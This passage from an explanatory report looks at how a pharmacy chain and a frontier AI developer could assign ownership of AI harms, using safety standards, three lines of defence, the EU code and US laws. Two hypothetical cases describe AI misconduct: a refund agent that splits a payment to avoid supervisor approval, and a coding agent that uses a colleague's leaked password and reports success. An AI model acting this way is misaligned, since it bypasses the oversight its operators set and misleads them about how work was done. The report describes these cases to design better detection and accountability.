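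A safety case can also become mere paperwork. According to Leverett and colleagues, the FDA in 2017 approved medical devices by reviewing documents, without testing how well the devices worked or how easy they were to use. An assessor could therefore read a well-argued file on the infusion pump without ever using the pump.

### Why a chatbot is harder to certify than a brake

A brake has a fairly stable specification. Under ISO 26262, the safety team first describes what the system should do, and the system is later tested against that description. The pharmacy could do this for its refund agent, because the agent has a limited job and few tools. It would struggle to do the same for a chatbot that answers any question about medicines. The developer of the underlying model has a still harder task, because its customers may use the same model to write poems, run a warehouse or advise a hospital.

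General-purpose use also makes it harder to judge whether people can avoid the harm. Carmakers may take into account a driver's ability to steer away from danger, but they have to validate that assumption. A chatbot's developer might assume that users will check important answers. That may be reasonable for a programmer who can run the code, but the father with a feverish child asked because he didn't know the answer.

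The third difficulty is failure rates. For the parts of a car that need the highest level of safety, Texas Instruments (2021) gives a limit of one random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Confirming this by testing a single part would take about 34,000 years without a failure, so engineers calculate the rate from what they know about the components. The refund agent that wrongs 20 customers a day makes a mistake every 72 minutes on average. The comparison is harsh, because most of those mistakes injure nobody and the car limit doesn't apply to software. But the hardware figure stays useful for as long as the manufacturer keeps making the same part, while the agent's error rate may change with the next model.

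When a car's design changes, engineers following ISO 26262 analyse how the modification affects safety, so they don't have to start again if only one component has changed. With a retrained AI model, nobody can yet say with confidence which behaviours have stayed the same. The developer can repeat its tests, but it can't reuse much of the old safety case by arguing that most of the system is unchanged.

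These differences limit what AI companies can copy from the standards, but they don't weaken the case for employing both safety and security specialists and requiring them to share findings. If anything, sharing findings matters more when the product changes every few months. The precedents support separate departments less strongly. Carmakers had safety engineers long before they saw any need for security specialists, so the division may result as much from history as from good design. The pharmacy would start from the opposite position, with a security team and no safety engineer.

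## How could an organisation divide the work?

The pharmacy already has a security team and could add a safety engineer, a compliance officer or both. It would then have to decide who is responsible for which harm. It has four main options: give everything to security, give everything to a new safety department, split the harms between departments, or make the department that uses the agent accountable and have others build the controls and check them.

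### One department for everything

If security owns everything, the CISO is accountable for all five classes of harm, and her on-call staff can suspend any agent. This is the cheapest option because the pharmacy already employs those staff. It usually fails on harms that nobody in the department would recognise, such as the inhaler reply.

The division of work can also fail inside the security department. SC Media divides AI security into four jobs, each done by different specialists: approving AI tools, controlling agents' accounts and permissions, securing applications that contain models, and detecting fraud that uses AI. If the CISO gives all four to the team that writes policy, nobody deals with flaws in the applications. None of the four includes checking whether a model's medical answers are right, so the CISO would have to add a fifth job for that.

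A separate safety department would probably start with that fifth job. Its head would formally have the authority to stop the agent, but the security staff would still hold the credentials needed to suspend it at 3 a.m. The safety department could provide its own night cover, but a week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five full-time staff once holidays are included. By Delcourt's estimate, a chain with 400 employees has four to six security staff in total. Having the on-call security staff suspend the agent whenever the safety department asks would be much cheaper.

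This option typically fails because other departments stop thinking about safety once it is someone else's job. Customer service might rewrite the agent's instructions without telling the safety department, which would learn of the change from a customer's complaint. A frontier developer can afford the staff more easily, but its head of safety would be accountable for the theft of model weights even though the security team ran nearly all the defences against it.

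### Splitting the harms between departments

The pharmacy could instead give attacks and misuse to security, malfunctions to customer service and the pharmacists, and diffuse harm to compliance. Each harm would then go to people who are likely to recognise it. The pharmacy wouldn't need a new department, so the main expense would be the time staff spend agreeing on boundaries and passing cases to one another. With four owners, six different pairs might disagree about who should handle a case.

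Each owner can stop the agent for their own class of harm. This works only once someone has identified the class, which may take days. It typically fails when every owner has a good reason to think a report belongs to someone else. SC Media suggests that a council look for such gaps while each team keeps its own work. A council can assign a new kind of risk to a team, but it can't respond to an incident in the middle of the night.

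Some survey evidence supports sharing the work. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 62% of organisations in Fastly's survey think shared responsibility makes incident response faster. However, that is their opinion, and the survey was about security breaches rather than wrong answers from AI systems.

### Making the business owner accountable

Under the fourth option, the department that wants an agent is responsible for what the agent does. Brian Blakley of Bellini Capital described a version of this to Help Net Security. In a recent pilot, his colleagues had agents make phone calls that employees used to make. Before the first call, a committee of business and technical leaders had to decide who would be responsible if an agent said the wrong thing.

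Under one arrangement, the business owner who authorised the agent is accountable for it, while the CISO and the heads of IT and technology answer for their own controls. IT, security and legal staff handle the investigation and repairs, and whoever funds the agent is responsible for the cost. Under Blakley's test for permissions, the agent needs approval to disclose a customer's data if a human caller would, even though the agent is faster.

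At the pharmacy, this would make the head of customer service accountable for the refund agent. She benefits from shorter queues, so she should also have to explain its mistakes. She would then have a reason to pay a pharmacist to check its replies.

But she could also accept a risk that falls on somebody who never agreed to it, such as a parent who receives a wrong dose. Blakley warns companies not to count a signed risk acceptance as a repair, because the signature usually leaves the danger in place. So the on-call security engineer and the duty pharmacist need the power to stop the agent without her consent. Restarting it should take more than one person's approval, so that she can't switch it back on alone.

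This option takes the most staff time because one group runs the agent, others maintain the controls, and somebody independent checks them all. The pharmacy might hire an outside auditor for a few weeks a year to do the independent check. This option typically fails when each group relies on the next. For example, the head of customer service might approve a risky change because she expects security to catch any problem, while security assumes she has considered the risk.

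### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies use a similar arrangement called the three lines of defence. The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line helps the first with specialist knowledge, and monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, independently checks the other two and reports to the board.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers. In the first line, responsibility starts with the manager of each product or the leader of each research project, and rises to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility between executives because that can dilute it. The second line consists mainly of the risk and legal teams, and a chief risk officer alone is accountable for the risk management process. He would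 generally not give this job to technical safety or ethics teams, because they rarely considered themselves responsible for risk management. Safety teams at the largest developers seem to do much more of this work now than they did in 2022.

Security can belong to more than one line. Schuett puts a legal team in the first line if it is responsible for making the company comply with the law, and in the second if it only gives advice. By the same test, a security team that runs the refund agent's permissions belongs in the first line, so someone else has to check those permissions. The same team could be in the second line for a system that another department runs.

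Schuett argues that the model could reveal risks that two teams each assume the other is handling. It would also help the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend heavily on what executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who doesn't report to those executives. Large technology companies already had internal auditors in 2022, though the auditors often neglected AI's risks to society. Research laboratories usually had none, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) addresses that gap.

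There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a small survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units.

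Critics say the second line often gets too close to the people who make money, or lacks the expertise to challenge them. It may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett quotes a common complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Internal audit has a reputation for arriving too late. An auditor who visited OpenAI every three months would probably have missed an attack that lasted three days, though she might have noticed beforehand that nobody was required to pass on warnings about the message board.

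### What do laws and public commitments require?

The most detailed official rules on dividing responsibility are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date the Act began applying to new general-purpose models, and 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

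The code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed that there would be about 5 to 15 of them, according to the statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter asks those companies to assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight: a board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
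- Ownership: executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the resulting risks, and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring: at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and monitors their work. This executive must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance: someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate, with outside help where appropriate.

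The last three closely resemble the three lines of defence. A CISO could take on support and monitoring if she sat among the top executives and ran neither research nor products. OpenAI's combined head of research and safety could be an owner, but couldn't also hold the monitoring role. A company that signs the code can presume that it has met this commitment if it follows these details, but another structure might also be acceptable. The company must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The list of responsibilities doesn't specify who can halt a training run.

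In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains that SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reporting within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

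New York's law comes closest to addressing who does what. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers decisions to deploy a model, the security of its weights and the response to incidents. National Law Review suggests that safety, engineering, security and legal staff all help to prepare the framework, along with designated managers. A company that follows this practical advice still has to choose an accountable owner.

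Neither the EU chapter nor the New York law would settle the matter for the pharmacy, which trains no frontier models. National Law Review notes that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't automatically make a business subject to New York's rules for developers. The law also addresses much larger harms than the pharmacy's chatbot is likely to cause. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that a "catastrophic risk" must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

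The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers the companies agreed to have: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both the team and the auditor. The accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method.

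The accord is clearer about who checks the controls than about who is responsible for the risk. Its internal team also checks and fixes the controls, roles that the three lines model would separate. The outside auditor could correct for this, but only if the company lets the auditor see enough.

None of this amounts to outside approval of a company's decision to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to validate developers' decisions to accept a risk before release. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI may expose a bad decision but can't veto it.

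### A table for the pharmacy

The next two tables show how hypothetical companies could divide the work. They combine the fourth option with the roles in the EU code and the examples used so far. The first is for a mid-sized pharmacy chain that deploys the refund agent on another company's model.

| Class of harm | Accountable owner | Control owners | Told first | Can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
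| Attack on the system | Head of customer service | Security for permissions and network limits; the provider for the model | On-call security engineer | On-call security engineer |
| Misuse by a user | Head of customer service | Finance for refund checks; security for customer logins | Finance's fraud desk | Fraud desk for payments; on-call security engineer for everything |
| Malfunction | Head of customer service for refunds; chief pharmacist for medical replies | Customer service for the agent's instructions; pharmacists for checking replies | Supervisor, or duty pharmacist if medicine is involved | Supervisor or duty pharmacist |
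| Misaligned action | Head of customer service | Security for permissions and logs; the provider for training | On-call security engineer | On-call security engineer |
| Diffuse harm from normal use | Head of customer service | Customer service for the wording of replies; a statistician for comparing groups of customers | Compliance officer | Compliance officer |

The head of customer service appears in every row, so she is accountable before anyone knows the cause. Medical replies are the exception, because she can't judge them. An outside auditor would check the whole arrangement each year and report to the board.

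Suppose the agent's instructions require the supervisor's approval for any refund over $100. A customer is owed $180 for a broken blood-pressure monitor. The agent pays her $90 twice and closes the case. Nobody attacked the agent, and its permissions allowed both payments because the payment system checked each one separately.

A bookkeeper notices the two payments and tells the fraud desk. The fraud desk finds that the customer was owed exactly $180 and closes the report. If it asks security, the engineer finds no hidden instructions in the customer's mail and no use of another account, so she sees no attack. The supervisor sees a satisfied customer and a quick resolution. Each has correctly decided that the case isn't the kind of problem they normally handle, but nobody has asked why the agent avoided the approval.

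The agent might have made a simple mistake, or it might have learned that cases close faster when no supervisor is involved, in which case the next refund might not be owed. The table assigns misaligned actions to the on-call security engineer, but she is asked only about fraud, so that is all she addresses.

The pharmacy could reduce this danger by sending her, by default, anything the agent does that nobody can explain. She would keep the case until somebody else accepted it in writing. She could also have the payment system add up refunds on the same order, which would close the loophole whatever the cause. She should still tell the provider, whose other customers may rely on similar approval rules.

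### A table for a frontier developer

A frontier developer has more specialists and can change the model itself. In this example, the head of research is accountable for models before release, and the head of product is accountable for them afterwards. A chief risk officer who runs neither department can hold back any release, and internal auditors report to the board.

| Class of harm | Accountable owner | Control owners | Told first | Can stop the system |
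|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the system | Head of research before release; head of product afterwards | Security for weights, networks and accounts; researchers for resistance to prompt injection | Security on-call | Security on-call |
| Misuse by a user | Head of product | Safeguards team for filters and account bans; outside specialists for testing | Safeguards on-call | Safeguards on-call |
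| Malfunction | Head of product | Product engineers; specialists in fields such as medicine | Product on-call | Product on-call or chief risk officer |
| Misaligned action | Head of research before release; head of product afterwards | Alignment researchers for training and monitoring; security for sandboxes | Security and alignment on-call, together | Either of them |
| Diffuse harm from normal use | Head of product | Social scientists for studies of users; designers for changes to the product | Chief risk officer | Chief risk officer |

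Schuett would probably object to two accountable executives. The arrangement is weakest when the company uses a model internally before selling it. For example, an engineer asks an unreleased coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent can't open a file it needs, so it finds a colleague's password in a shared log, uses it, fixes the test and reports success.

The engineer tells the security team, which resets the password, removes it from the log and closes the case as a leaked credential. This is competent security work, but the model may still look for passwords whenever it gets stuck. The head of research may now see the model as a working tool, while the head of product considers it unreleased. The alignment researcher on call hears nothing because nobody has described the event as a misaligned action. OpenAI's responders made a similar mistake in early July when they repaired the shared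 service and resumed the tests.

Offering more ways to report a concern doesn't necessarily help. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, as updated in July 2026, lists three main channels for staff with concerns about AI safety: an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of the company's services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the company's safety commitments. The borrowed password doesn't clearly belong in any of these. An unsure engineer might choose the forum, where the report would probably get the slowest response.

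The company could instead base the first alert on something anyone can observe, such as an agent using access that nobody gave it. Both on-call specialists would then get the alert, and neither could close it alone. The trigger has to be fairly narrow. If the company ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 set off the alert, there would be ten alerts a day. At half an hour each, they would take five hours of each specialist's day. If one task in 1,000 set it off, there would be 1,000 alerts a day, which would take each specialist 500 hours, and people would soon ignore them.

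Misfiling an incident can also delay the company's report to regulators. If the agent had used the password to get into another company's computers and caused a serious breach, the EU code would call for an initial report within five days. But the five days start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a security team that had filed the case as a leaked password might not discover that for weeks.
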